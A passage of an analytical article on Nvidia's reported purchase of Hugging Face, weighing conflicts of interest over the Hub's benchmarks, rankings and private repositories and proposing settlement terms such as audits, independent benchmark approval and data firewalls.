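Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Morningstar's *Nvidia* points out a possible conflict of interest, because Nvidia makes its own language model, Nemotron. In August, Nvidia also signed a $6 billion agreement with Poolside, another developer of open-weight models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. Stan reports that Nvidia is in talks to buy Reflection AI or invest more in it.

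The conflict is most serious where the Hub sets standards. Hugging Face decides which tests become official benchmarks and runs the service behind the "verified" badge. Suppose a university proposes a test of whether models help with cyberattacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron does badly on it. Hugging Face's staff would have to decide whether to put that test on a page that millions of developers use. Even if the staff judged it fairly, other developers couldn't be sure of that and might stop trusting the benchmarks.

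The retention payments make this harder. If the $1 billion comes as Nvidia shares, which seems likely, the people who make these decisions will personally gain when Nvidia's share price rises.

Owning the Hub could also give Nvidia information about its competitors. Developers keep unreleased models in private repositories there, and Nvidia could learn from the Hub's records which models are gaining users before anyone else knows.

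Delangue answers that "everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it", meaning they can copy the code and start their own version. Kerravala considers this a stronger safeguard than any promise, because Nvidia is paying for users' trust and would lose it by favouring itself. Morningstar thinks developers are unlikely to leave unless Nvidia clearly favours itself on the platform.

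The threat of leaving would probably stop Nvidia from doing anything blatant, such as blocking another company's chips, but it is a poor defence against small changes in ranking that few people can detect. A copy of the code wouldn't come with the Hub's 3 million models or its users. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face's software library contacts the Hub by default, so a competitor would have to persuade developers to change their settings.

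noze also compares the deal with Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Nvidia promised to keep licensing the designs to everyone. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase anyway, and Nvidia abandoned it in 2022. The Hub is different in that its software is mostly open source, but the competitors' worry is similar.

### Terms that would bind Nvidia

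Nvidia's money and its control over standards don't have to come together. If the Justice Department objects to the sale, it could go to court to block it or negotiate a settlement that a court would enforce. Terms along these lines would deal with most of the conflict:

- The Hub would publish its main rules for ranking models and choosing defaults. An outside auditor with access to its records would check each year whether Nvidia's products get better treatment than similar ones.
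- People whom Nvidia neither employs nor appoints would approve official benchmarks and hear appeals about removals. They would also decide any complaint about one of Nvidia's own models.
- Nvidia's chip and model teams would have no access to private repositories or unpublished data about other companies' models.
- Users could move their models, cards and test results to another hub in bulk, and Hugging Face's software would make it easy to choose that hub.
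- The terms would last for at least ten years, apply to any later owner and give affected developers a way to complain to the auditor.

The audit would need tests. For example, the auditor could take 100 pairs of similar models, one from Nvidia and one from another developer, and compare their rankings in the same searches. If Nvidia's model ranked higher in 80 pairs, the Hub would have to explain why. Better documentation might be a good explanation, but the auditor could check that too.

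Rules like these are hard to police for ten years, especially when the company knows much more about its systems than the auditor does. Moving the most sensitive decisions out of Nvidia's control would be simpler. Hugging Face could give the model card template, the list of official benchmarks and the rules for the verified badge to a foundation, as it did with safetensors. But the foundation would need some of its own staff, or Hugging Face's employees would still be in charge.

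A competition settlement probably wouldn't cover money for outside safety work, because the law behind it is meant to protect competition. Nvidia would have to commit the money separately, in a contract with a foundation or another independent body that chose the projects. Even 1% of Hugging Face's current revenue would be $1.5 million a year, enough for about three teams of the size Inspect Evals was trying to fund in 2025.
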